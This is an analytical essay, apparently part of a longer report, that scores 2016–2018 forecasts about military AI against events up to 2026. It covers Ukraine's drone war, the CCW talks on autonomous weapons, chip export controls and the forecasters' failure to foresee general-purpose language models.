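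Ukraine has adapted quickly in the middle of a chaotic war, but partly by building the kind of institutions that Lindsay considers necessary, so it is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Units upload video of their strikes, officials check it, and the units earn points to spend on drones in an online shop. This rewards equipment that works and sends money to the people who use it best, though it also favours whatever a camera can record. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit, collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews. It told Reuters in December 2024 that it had two million hours of footage, which developers can use to train AI. Workshops close to the front change radios and software within days, much like the repairs Parnas described.

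Lindsay's argument is weakest on the supply of data. A long war with millions of drone flights produces as much training data as many businesses could, even though wars may be rare. The argument is stronger on stable tasks, because even with video from all those flights, Ukrainian software has made most progress on terminal guidance, a narrow job that looks much the same from one attack to the next. An army at peace has neither the daily data nor the pressure to change its rules, and nobody would get a second attempt in a nuclear crisis.

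## Treaties and controls on technology

Slow procurement and disputes with suppliers have delayed some military uses of AI. Governments could also limit these uses deliberately, by signing treaties or restricting access to the necessary parts. Most forecasters in 2017 and 2018 doubted that treaties would work.

Allen and Chan compared AI with aircraft. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague banned bombing from the air, but the restraint did not last and did not prevent air war in 1914–1918. Allen and Chan expected AI to be just as hard to resist, so they called outright bans on its military and intelligence uses unrealistic and preferred "safe and effective technology management". Greg Allen told *Wired* that armies around the world had reached much the same conclusion (Simonite 2017, *AI Could Revolutionize War as much as Nukes*). But one of the report's 11 recommendations was that American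 officials study which uses of AI to restrict by treaty.

O'Hanlon thought limits on autonomous weapons would be hard to negotiate because Russia opposed them. Geist and Lohn report that participants at RAND's second workshop seemed to agree that the laws and norms against the spread of nuclear weapons could not be copied for AI. They considered controlling data, skilled people or computing hardware instead. Several AI researchers thought that the shortage of skilled people was temporary and that better simulations would make data less important, which left hardware as the remaining option. Only a few factories made graphics processors, the chips used to train most neural networks, so "some sort of control regime" might be possible. Many other participants doubted it. At the third workshop, some participants thought that controlling AI itself would require unacceptable measures such as interning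 researchers.

The 1899 ban is a weaker precedent than Allen and Chan suggested. It covered bombs dropped from balloons and similar new craft, lasted only five years and expired before anyone had a useful bomber. Governments renewed it in 1907, but Germany, France and Russia did not sign. The episode shows that a ban achieves little without the leading military powers. It does not show that armies will break any ban they accept, and they have largely complied with the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people. However, blinding lasers were much less useful than aircraft, which is probably not true of autonomous weapons.

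### Ten years of talks in Geneva

The laser ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement designed so that members could add rules on particular weapons. In December 2016 Human Rights Watch urged CCW members to set up an expert group on autonomous weapons, with a ban as the eventual aim. They agreed to the group that month, and it first met in November 2017. But the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and its members have not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

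The UN General Assembly decides by vote, which makes it easier to see who supports what.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| October 2026, in committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

These votes were on different questions, since the 2023 resolution asked for a report, the 2024 one asked for consultations, and the 2026 one called on the CCW to move to negotiations. Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel joined the United States in voting against the 2026 resolution, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

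Support for a binding treaty is also smaller than these totals, because "an instrument" can be voluntary. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that at the CCW's review conference in November 2026, campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The convention has 128 members.

Before the conference, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft protocol by 2028. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted to finish in one year. On the first day, Russia held up the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then changed. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but the final wording he gives matches other accounts.

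| Stage | What the expert group would do |
|---|---|
| Proposal in October | Negotiate a protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
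| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its chief delegate said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, JURIST reports, while the United States wanted voluntary norms. The members will not decide whether the result should be binding until after the drafting. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* said a protocol "remains a possibility".

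The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty (ICRC, 2026). After nine years of expert meetings, the members have a deadline but have not agreed on what to produce.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s after CCW talks produced only weak limits. That effort produced a treaty by the end of 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Since 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left because they fear a Russian attack. Such a treaty can still discourage its members from using or trading the weapons, but it does not bind the armies most likely to fight a large war.

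### Promises instead of treaties

Governments have found it easier to agree on non-binding statements. In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries have since endorsed, though not China or Russia. The endorsing countries promise, among other things, to test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version in November 2023 left that out.

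The main rivals, the United States and China, signed neither of two later agreements on AI. The first was a statement on military AI, which 35 of the 85 countries present signed at a summit in Spain in February 2026. The second, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, was announced on 9 November 2026 and deals mainly with AI safety in general. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it. Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised to share warnings of serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines.

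Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use them. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control these decisions, the first time the United States and China had said so jointly. Congress wrote a similar principle into American law the following month. Russia has made no similar joint statement with the United States.

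Leaders gave up little by making these promises, because none is known to want a machine to make the decision. The promises also include no means of verification. When the General Assembly considered a broader resolution on AI in nuclear command in late 2025, the United States and Russia voted against it.

Nuclear arms control methods transfer badly to AI, in large part because compliance is harder to verify. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors could visit bases and count missiles and warheads. An inspector who examined a drone could not tell whether it would let a person choose the target, because its owner could change the software the next day. RAND's participants thought sensor platforms, such as satellites, would be easier to monitor. No government has negotiated limits of that kind for AI, and New START expired in February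 2026.

### Chips as a point of control

The AI researchers' idea about hardware has come closest to being put into practice. On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence, which officials would normally refuse, to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The rules also cover chips made in other countries with American technology, which gives Washington power over TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the best AI chips. A second set of rules restricts exports of chipmaking machines, to make it harder for China to build its own factories. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced of these machines, and the Netherlands and Japan added their own restrictions in 2023.

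To decide which chips to restrict, the rules use a performance score:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

In 2022 a chip needed a US export licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 did 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16). Nvidia then designed the A800 for China, which had the same score but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the United States removed the data speed condition, and Nvidia designed the H20, which had a lower score.

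| Nvidia chip | Score | Link, gigabytes per second | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, and again from that summer |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | Refused until a change of policy in December 2025 |

American policy on chip exports changed repeatedly in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule limiting how many chips most countries could buy, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May. In April the government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per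 cent. In January 2026 a new rule replaced the near-automatic refusal of export licences for chips of that class with case-by-case decisions, and required buyers to show that they would not use the chips for military purposes. The Chinese government discouraged its companies from depending on American chips.

The researchers were right that the small number of chip factories would give governments a point of control. The controls probably contributed to China's lag in AI models, though smuggling has made the controls less effective. The scale of the smuggling is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips reached China in 2024.

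These controls are meant to preserve an advantage, much like the Cold War committee through which Western countries kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. They are not arms control, because the United States accepts no limit on its own chips or weapons in return. Their purpose also explains why Washington could trade the restrictions for revenue, which would make little sense if it considered the chips too dangerous for anyone to have.

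The controls also do little to restrict the weapons discussed in Geneva. They cover chips for data centres, where companies train large models, but a drone that recognises a truck needs only a small computer. Nvidia's Orin computers for robots score at most about 2,200, less than half the 2022 threshold. Separate sanctions ban sales of such parts to Russia, but its arms makers still get them. Chip controls might therefore slow the development of the largest military models without preventing cheap autonomous weapons.

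### How the claims scored

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and Chan: preventing wider military use of AI is "likely impossible" | Held up | Use has spread widely, and no agreement has stopped it |
| Allen and Chan: outright bans are unrealistic | Not yet due | No ban exists, but the Geneva talks continue until 2028 |
| O'Hanlon: limits are hard to negotiate because of Russia | Held up | Russia blocked even the word "negotiate" |
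| RAND participants: nuclear-style control will not transfer to AI | Not yet due | No such system exists, but the report looks ahead to 2040 |
| Some RAND participants: chip factories might allow a control regime | Held up in part | Controls exist, but they are one-sided and leaky |

The two claims that are still open have held up so far. O'Hanlon's explanation was correct but incomplete, because American opposition would probably have prevented a treaty by consensus even if Russia had agreed to one.

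### Can a forecast of failure cause it?

Campaigners for a ban reply that calling it impossible helps to make it so. They argue that a government that expects the talks to fail sends junior diplomats and starts building weapons in case its rivals do, and that the rivals see this and build their own.

This can happen, but only under certain conditions. Let q be the chance that a rival will also give up the weapon, B what a government gains if both give it up, and L what it loses if it does so alone. Giving up the weapon is worthwhile only if

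q > L / (B + L)

If B and L are equal, q must be above 50 per cent. A forecast that lowers a government's estimate of q from 60 to 40 per cent would then change its decision. But if a government would rather keep the weapon even when its rival gives it up, B is negative and no forecast will change its decision.

Russia's behaviour in Geneva looks more like the second case. By Saturday morning the text required consensus, so Russia could have vetoed any final treaty, but it still refused to start negotiating. A government worried mainly that others would cheat or stay out had little reason to fear talks on those terms. Russia had also called the expert group premature in December 2016, seven months before Allen and Chan published. This is fairly good evidence that the forecast did not cause Russia's opposition. It is weaker evidence about the United States, whose officials were among the intended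 readers of these reports.

Internal records would help to settle the matter if they showed officials rejecting a treaty they wanted because they thought it had no chance. Researchers could also randomly give some officials a pessimistic forecast and others a neutral one, and compare their support for negotiations. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would provide a third test. If governments that had called a ban unrealistic joined after others had signed, pessimism had probably helped to block one. If the United States, Russia and Israel stayed out and kept building the weapons, the forecasters would have been right about those governments, though possibly wrong about everyone else.

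## Which kinds of reasoning predicted well

Fifty-five claims from the eight subjects have a verdict. The table gives one overall verdict for each claim that had separate verdicts on capability, timing and consequence. The horizon is the forecaster's own deadline or, if there was none, the last year the report covers. "Type" shows whether a claim depends mainly on sensors, software, both or something else. Several of Allen and Chan's entries were scenarios, not firm predictions.

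| Claim | Year | Horizon | Main reasoning | Type | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammes; Allen and Chan: drones become numerous | 2016–17 | None | Falling cost | Sensor | Held up |
| Allen and Chan: a drone might cost $50 | 2017 | None | Falling cost | Sensor | Too vague to score |
| Allen and Chan: weak states and armed groups gain precision strike | 2017 | None | Falling cost | Sensor | Held up |
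| O'Hanlon: some drones get through defences | 2018 | 2040 | Countermeasures | Other | Held up |
| Hammes: numbers alone overwhelm air defences | 2016–20 | None | Falling cost | Other | Held up in part |
| O'Hanlon: many countries can attack parked aircraft with swarms | 2018 | 2038 | Falling cost | Software | Not yet due |
| Hammes: swarms fight in wars | 2016 | None | Software progress | Software | Held up in part |
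| Allen and Chan: large platforms become obsolete | 2017 | None | Falling cost | Mixed | Too vague to score |
| Hammes: crewed aircraft become obsolete | 2020 | 2025 | Falling cost | Software | Failed |
| Hammes: drones bring back trench warfare | 2016 | None | Analogy | Sensor | Held up in part |
| Selva: a robot that decides whether to kill | 2016 | About 2026 | Software progress | Software | Held up in part |
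| Hammes: jamming forces autonomy | 2016 | None | Countermeasures | Software | Held up in part |
| Russia: 30 per cent of combat power robotic | 2015 | 2025 | Official plans | Other | Too vague to score |
| Bondarev: AI can replace a pilot | 2017 | None | Software progress | Software | Held up in part |
| Scharre: autonomous weapons fail all at once | 2016 | None | Analogy | Software | Not yet due |
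| Allen and Chan: autonomous weapons are the bulk of armed forces | 2017 | None | Software progress | Software | Not yet due |
| Allen and Chan: daily pictures and analysis of the whole Earth | 2017 | None | Software progress | Mixed | Held up in part |
| Allen and Chan: an advantage like codebreaking | 2017 | None | Analogy | Software | Not yet due |
| Husain and Allen: hyperwar | 2017 | None | Software progress | Software | Held up in part |
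| Allen and Chan: surveillance ends guerrilla war | 2017 | None | Software progress | Mixed | Not yet due |
| Lieber and Press: accurate warheads destroy silos | 2017 | None | Physics | Other | Held up |
| Geist and Lohn: AI exposes mobile launchers | 2018 | 2040 | Software progress | Mixed | Not yet due |
| O'Hanlon: submarines stay hard to find | 2018 | 2040 | Physics | Sensor | Not yet due |
| RAND's Subversionists: enemies trick the AI | 2018 | 2040 | Countermeasures | Software | Held up in part |
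| Geist and Lohn: fear of tracking speeds arms races | 2018 | 2040 | Institutions | Other | Held up in part |
| Geist and Lohn: fear of tracking worsens crises | 2018 | 2040 | Institutions | Other | Not yet due |
| Geist and Lohn: AI can advise on escalation | 2018 | 2040 | Software progress | Software | Held up |
| Geist and Lohn: AI is superhuman at parts of wargames | 2018 | 2040 | Software progress | Software | Held up in part |
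| Geist and Lohn: commanders trust AI too much | 2018 | 2040 | Institutions | Other | Not yet due |
| Horowitz and colleagues: insecure nuclear powers automate most | 2019 | None | Institutions | Other | Held up in part |
| Boulanin and colleagues: nuclear forces adopt AI slowly | 2020 | None | Institutions | Other | Held up |
| Lowther and McGiffin: America may need a "dead hand" | 2019 | None | Countermeasures | Other | Too vague to score |
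| Scharre: flash war | 2018 | None | Analogy | Other | Not yet due |
| Allen and Chan: capital replaces labour in hacking | 2017 | None | Falling cost | Software | Held up in part |
| Brundage and colleagues: cheaper, commoner attacks | 2018 | 2023 | Falling cost | Software | Held up in part |
| Allen and Chan: cyber defenders must let software act alone | 2017 | None | Countermeasures | Software | Held up in part |
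| Allen and Chan: stolen military AI tools spread | 2017 | None | Falling cost | Other | Not yet due |
| Allen and Chan: cyberweapons often kill | 2017 | None | Falling cost | Software | Not yet due |
| Allen and Chan: amateurs forge realistic video | 2017 | None | Falling cost | Software | Held up |
| Allen and Chan: trust in evidence erodes | 2017 | None | Falling cost | Software | Held up in part |
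| Allen and Chan: forged orders confuse armies | 2017 | None | Falling cost | Software | Not yet due |
| Allen and Chan: forgeries threaten an economy or government | 2017 | None | Falling cost | Software | Not yet due |
| China: keep up with the leaders in AI | 2017 | 2020 | Official plans | Other | Held up in part |
| China: lead in some AI technologies | 2017 | 2025 | Official plans | Other | Held up in part |
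| China: be the main centre of AI innovation | 2017 | 2030 | Official plans | Other | Not yet due |
| Kania: China may have the potential to match America in AI | 2017 | None | Official plans | Other | Too vague to score |
| Kania: China's military is a true peer | 2017 | None | Official plans | Other | Held up in part |
| O'Hanlon: China or Russia may lead military innovation | 2018 | 2040 | Official plans | Other | Held up in part |
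| Allen and Chan: small advanced countries gain power | 2017 | None | Falling cost | Other | Held up in part |
| Allen and Chan: firms hold the technology and clash with governments | 2017 | None | Institutions | Other | Held up |
| Allen and Chan: preventing wider military use is "likely impossible" | 2017 | None | Analogy | Other | Held up |
| Allen and Chan: outright bans are unrealistic | 2017 | None | Analogy | Other | Not yet due |
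| O'Hanlon: Russia makes limits hard to negotiate | 2018 | 2040 | Institutions | Other | Held up |
| RAND participants: nuclear-style control will not transfer | 2018 | 2040 | Analogy | Other | Not yet due |
| RAND participants: chip factories might allow control | 2018 | 2040 | Institutions | Other | Held up in part |

Ten claims held up, 22 held up in part, one failed, 17 are not yet due and five are too vague to score. These counts are not a success rate, because 34 of the claims had no deadline and so could not fail by running out of time. Only six claims had a deadline that has passed. Of those, none held up in full, four held up in part, one failed and one was too vague to score.

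### O'Hanlon's ratings for 2020–2040

In 2018, O'Hanlon made the clearest forecast of a difference between sensors and software. He surveyed sensors separately from computers and explained what he expected of each.

| Technology | Expected change by 2040 |
|---|---|
| Sonar | Gradual improvement, offset by quieter submarines |
| Magnetic detectors | Slow and gradual |
| Radar | Steady progress, partly from cleverer use of data it already collects |
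| Chemical and nuclear detectors | Gradual, and they must still be close to the material |
| Biological detectors | Moderate or moderately fast |
| Infrared and laser sensors | Cheaper, and much more widely available |
| Computers | Rapid progress, even if chips improve more slowly than before |
| Robotics | Dramatic improvement |
| AI and big data | High odds of major breakthroughs |

So far this ranking looks right. Programs can now carry out most steps in a network intrusion or assess a nuclear crisis in plain English, which meets O'Hanlon's test for revolutionary change. No type of sensor is publicly known to have changed as much.

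But a technology that improves quickly is not necessarily easy to forecast. In *Military Innovation and Technological Change*, O'Hanlon (2022) still expected any military revolution before 2040 to come from digital technology. He also judged that the robot Selva had placed about a decade away in 2016 was "still close to a decade away". The expected direction of change was right, but by his estimate the robot was no nearer after six years.

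### Did forecasts about sensors do better?

A claim is sensor-driven if it could have come true with the same software, as long as sensors kept improving and spreading after the forecast appeared. It is software-driven if it could have come true with better software and the same sensors. A claim that needs both is mixed, and one that depends mainly on something else, such as a government's decision or a warhead's accuracy, is "other". Putting sensors on more vehicles counts as better sensing.

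The next table leaves out claims that are too vague to judge. Each cell shows, in order, how many claims held up, held up in part, failed and are not yet due.

| Way of sorting | Sensor-driven | Software-driven |
|---|---|---|
| As in the main table | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 2, 11, 1, 7 |
| Photographing and analysing the Earth counted separately | 3, 1, 0, 1 | 2, 11, 1, 8 |
| Doubtful drone claims moved to "other" | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2, 11, 1, 7 |
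| Doubtful drone claims moved to software | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4, 12, 1, 7 |

Under the first way of sorting, two of the three settled sensor-driven claims held up in full, compared with two of the 14 settled software-driven ones. Chance could easily explain this difference. If the four full successes were distributed at random among these 17 claims, at least two would be sensor-driven about 12 per cent of the time.

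The result also depends on the claims that drones would become numerous, give weak states precision strike and bring back trench warfare. They count as sensor-driven only because drones carry cameras and navigation receivers. If they are attributed to cheap motors and factories instead, the only sensor-driven claim left is O'Hanlon's about submarines, which is still open. The classification of the one failure, Hammes's claim about crewed aircraft, is also doubtful. It counts as software-driven because drones would need programs to replace the pilot, but it could also count as mixed, which would leave no failures among the software-driven claims.

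Allen and Chan's claim about the Earth's surface offers a fairer comparison than any of these counts, because the same people made both halves of it at the same time. The daily pictures came within months, while there is still no public sign of the daily analysis. This favours forecasts about sensors, but one example cannot establish a rule.

### Ordinary cameras over Ukraine

Ukraine is the hardest case to sort, because the battlefield became easier to watch without much improvement in the cameras. What changed was the number of drones carrying them. If one drone can watch an area a and spends a share t of its time in the air, watching a larger area A continuously takes about

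n = A / (a × t)

drones. Suppose an army wants to watch a belt 30 kilometres deep along a front of 970 kilometres, or about 29,000 square kilometres. If each drone covers 10 square kilometres and flies a quarter of the time, the army needs about 11,600 drones, plus replacements for those it loses. A camera that covers 20 per cent more ground, roughly the most that O'Hanlon's "moderate" change allows, reduces the number by a sixth. Ukraine's output of drones grew at least fivefold between 2023 and 2025.

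O'Hanlon rated how good each sensor would be but didn't estimate how many people would buy, so he could be right about the sensors and still underestimate their effect. He came close to foreseeing the numbers, because he expected infrared sensors to get cheaper and thought that swarms of robots, "usable as both sensors and weapons", might mature. Hammes did foresee the numbers, but he expected software to make them possible by replacing pilots. His reasoning therefore makes his forecast a software-driven success, although what happened was closer to sensor-driven.

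The effect may also depend on where the war is. *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* (Laird, 2026) summarises an August 2026 interview in which O'Hanlon said that drones had almost ended unobserved movement along the Ukrainian front, but only because that front had barely moved for years. An army that does not know where the enemy will come from cannot place thousands of FPV drones on every possible route.

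The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), a Washington think tank, goes further, arguing that the trends in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs. It points to the trouble Iran's drones have caused American and Gulf forces. That is good evidence that cheap attack drones are useful outside Ukraine, but weak evidence about constant observation, because bases and energy plants don't move, so an attacker can look up their positions in advance.

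### Costs, physics, plans and enemies

Sorting the same 55 claims by their main line of argument gives these totals.

| Main reasoning | Held up | Held up in part | Failed | Not yet due | Too vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling cost | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Software progress | 1 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Institutions | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Analogy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Official plans | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
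| Countermeasures | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Physics | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Falling costs were a good guide to who would get a weapon but a poor guide to its effect on the enemy. The war with Iran gave further support to reasoning from cost. Horowitz and Kahn, in *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, call the result of falling costs "precise mass", the use of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons in large numbers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Iran sent one-way drones against military bases and energy facilities in countries such as Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Talmadge and Karlin (2026), in *The end of the American way of war*, argue that the war undermined the belief that forward bases and surface ships are safe from attack. But Iran's drones did not make those bases or ships useless, so the war does not show that they are obsolete.

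O'Hanlon's Brookings essay *The role of AI in future warfare* has the same gap in its calculation about sea mines. The approach to the Latvian port of Riga is about 40 miles wide, so a line of armed underwater drones spaced one mile apart would take 40 drones. Several such lines might take 200 to 500 drones and cost no more than several hundred million dollars. The calculation shows that Russia could afford to threaten the port, but not whether the drones would work together for weeks underwater or how many NATO's own robots would find first.

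Arguments from physics are strongest when used to predict what will not happen. In a 2021 essay for Defense News, O'Hanlon recalled that NATO aircraft over Kosovo in 1999 stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences, and that the usual spring cloud made it hard to find small Serbian units from that height. Anyone who knew both facts could have doubted predictions of a quick victory from the air.

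Physics is much less useful for predicting prices and purchases. In 2018 O'Hanlon doubted SpaceX's claim that its Falcon Heavy rocket would cut launch costs by more than 75 per cent compared with the Delta IV, and suggested that 25 per cent was more realistic. At list prices and with full loads, the saving has been roughly 80 per cent. He also wrote that rail guns, which fire shells with electricity, might soon replace ordinary guns on some large ships. Rail guns are physically possible, but the US Navy stopped developing its own in 2021.

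None of the claims based on official plans held up in full. Governments announce targets to attract money and impress rivals, and they sometimes decide afterwards what counts as meeting them. O'Hanlon's survey cited an American plan to build a prototype laser by 2021 to protect aircraft from missiles. The Air Force ended the programme in 2024 without testing the laser on a fighter. A plan is still useful evidence of where a government will spend money, and China did become a leader in some kinds of AI.

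Most claims based on analogies are still open because they seldom include dates. Analogies can also direct attention to the wrong thing. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons raises the questions of who has it and how to stop others from getting it. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* instead compared AI with the internal combustion engine and electricity, which raises the questions of how fast it will spread and who will reorganise to use it. Both have mattered a great deal in Ukraine.

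Arguments based on institutions have the best record, with three full successes among six settled claims. But several of these were fairly safe forecasts that governments and companies would keep behaving as they already did. Someone who had predicted "no change" in Russia's position on arms control would have scored just as well. Institutions can still explain delays that technology cannot, as Lindsay argues. Laird reports that the US Army's acting chief, General Chris LaNeve, decided to turn a new drone battalion created by his predecessor into an airborne infantry unit. O'Hanlon worried that new leaders sometimes drop a project because it was someone else's.

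Forecasters who expected countermeasures were usually right that the enemy would respond, but often wrong about how. Few imagined car tyres on bombers or fibre-optic cables on drones. Still, considering the enemy's response would have improved the boldest claims about cost. A forecaster who assumed that defenders would stop most drones could have predicted huge numbers of them, but would probably not have written that they would overwhelm any air defence.

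### The programs almost nobody described

The forecasts' largest omission was the general-purpose language model, a single program that can write, translate, answer questions, produce code and advise on a crisis. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) shows what well-informed scientists expected just before such models appeared. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, wrote it after the Pentagon's research office asked them to explain recent progress in AI.

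JASON listed language processing as one of several fields, including computer vision, robotics and planning, and noted that experts in one often knew little about another. It said deep learning needed many examples, each paired with the right answer. It saw a revolution in AI but "no present signs" of one in artificial general intelligence (programs with the full range of human abilities). It thought the recent breakthroughs might affect that goal "only modestly".

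In one passage, JASON came close to predicting what followed. It showed a street scene with an accordion player and said that no program could discuss whether a passer-by would put money in the player's tip bag, but that with enough data on human behaviour, deep learning might one day do so plausibly. JASON's chapter on hardware also included a short section on attention networks. Attention is the central technique in the transformer, which appeared five months later.

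Language models got around the shortage of labelled examples by learning to predict the next word in ordinary text, where the correct answer is already in the text. Because that text covers almost every subject, one program could learn many tasks that researchers had studied in separate fields.

JASON was too optimistic about machines in the physical world. It wrote that policy was limiting self-driving vehicles more than technology was, but Waymo did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. JASON correctly warned that deep learning was weak on qualities the military needs, such as being dependable and easy to verify, and that people had little intuition for how it fails. Language models that invent passwords during a cyberattack show the same unreliability.

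Other reports had similar gaps. The Defense Science Board expected language processing in the near term but judgement in the long term, as if the two would arrive separately. In April 2018, the Congressional Research Service listed military AI research in intelligence, logistics, cyber operations, command and vehicles, but no program that could work across all of them. Cummings and colleagues divided AI's work into analytical, predictive and operational roles. CNAS (2018) expected AI to make propaganda more efficient and widespread, but its examples were bots, tailored advertisements and algorithms that promote inflammatory posts.

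Forecasters in 2016 and 2017 had little reason to expect such language models. Later forecasters had more reason, because OpenAI's GPT-2 was writing coherent paragraphs by February 2019. That September, slides from MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019), a defence research centre, limited its study to "Narrow AI not General AI". NDU Press (2019), which belongs to the Pentagon's National Defense University, published a complaint that the national security community lacked a detailed understanding of the technologies and when they might mature. In January 2022, a year and a half after GPT-3, O'Hanlon still used programs that identify missiles in photographs or people in crowds as examples of AI.

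The omission made some forecasts too cautious and barely affected others. AI advice on escalation became possible well over a decade before Geist and Lohn's deadline. Cheap automated cyberattacks came later than Brundage and colleagues expected, and largely through language models that could write and run the tools themselves. Language models have so far contributed much less to swarms or to drones that choose their own targets, because a small drone cannot carry the computers the largest models need.

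### How far the counts can be trusted

Many of the 55 claims are not independent. Allen and Chan made or shared 20 of them, and most of the verdicts on drones depend on the war in Ukraine. If that war had ended in its first month, several claims that count as successes would still be undecided. Forecasters also read the same research and quoted one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

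The claims were sorted after their outcomes were known, which makes it easy to choose categories that produce a neat result. A better test would have several people who don't know the outcomes sort the claims from their original wording, then check how often they agree. Such people would be hard to find now for the drone claims, but the test is still possible for forecasts whose deadlines haven't passed.

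Time horizons also favour forecasts that a technology will spread over forecasts that one will be invented, because a technology that is spreading already exists. Armed groups were already using drones when Allen and Chan wrote about them, and private companies already led in AI.

The open claims could still change the comparison considerably. If all seven open software-driven claims fail, two of the 21 software-driven claims will have held up in full, or about 10 per cent. If all seven come true, nine will have, or 43 per cent. Two or three of the four sensor-driven claims will have held up in full. Sensor-driven claims would still have the higher rate in either case, but only if the drone claims count as sensor-driven.
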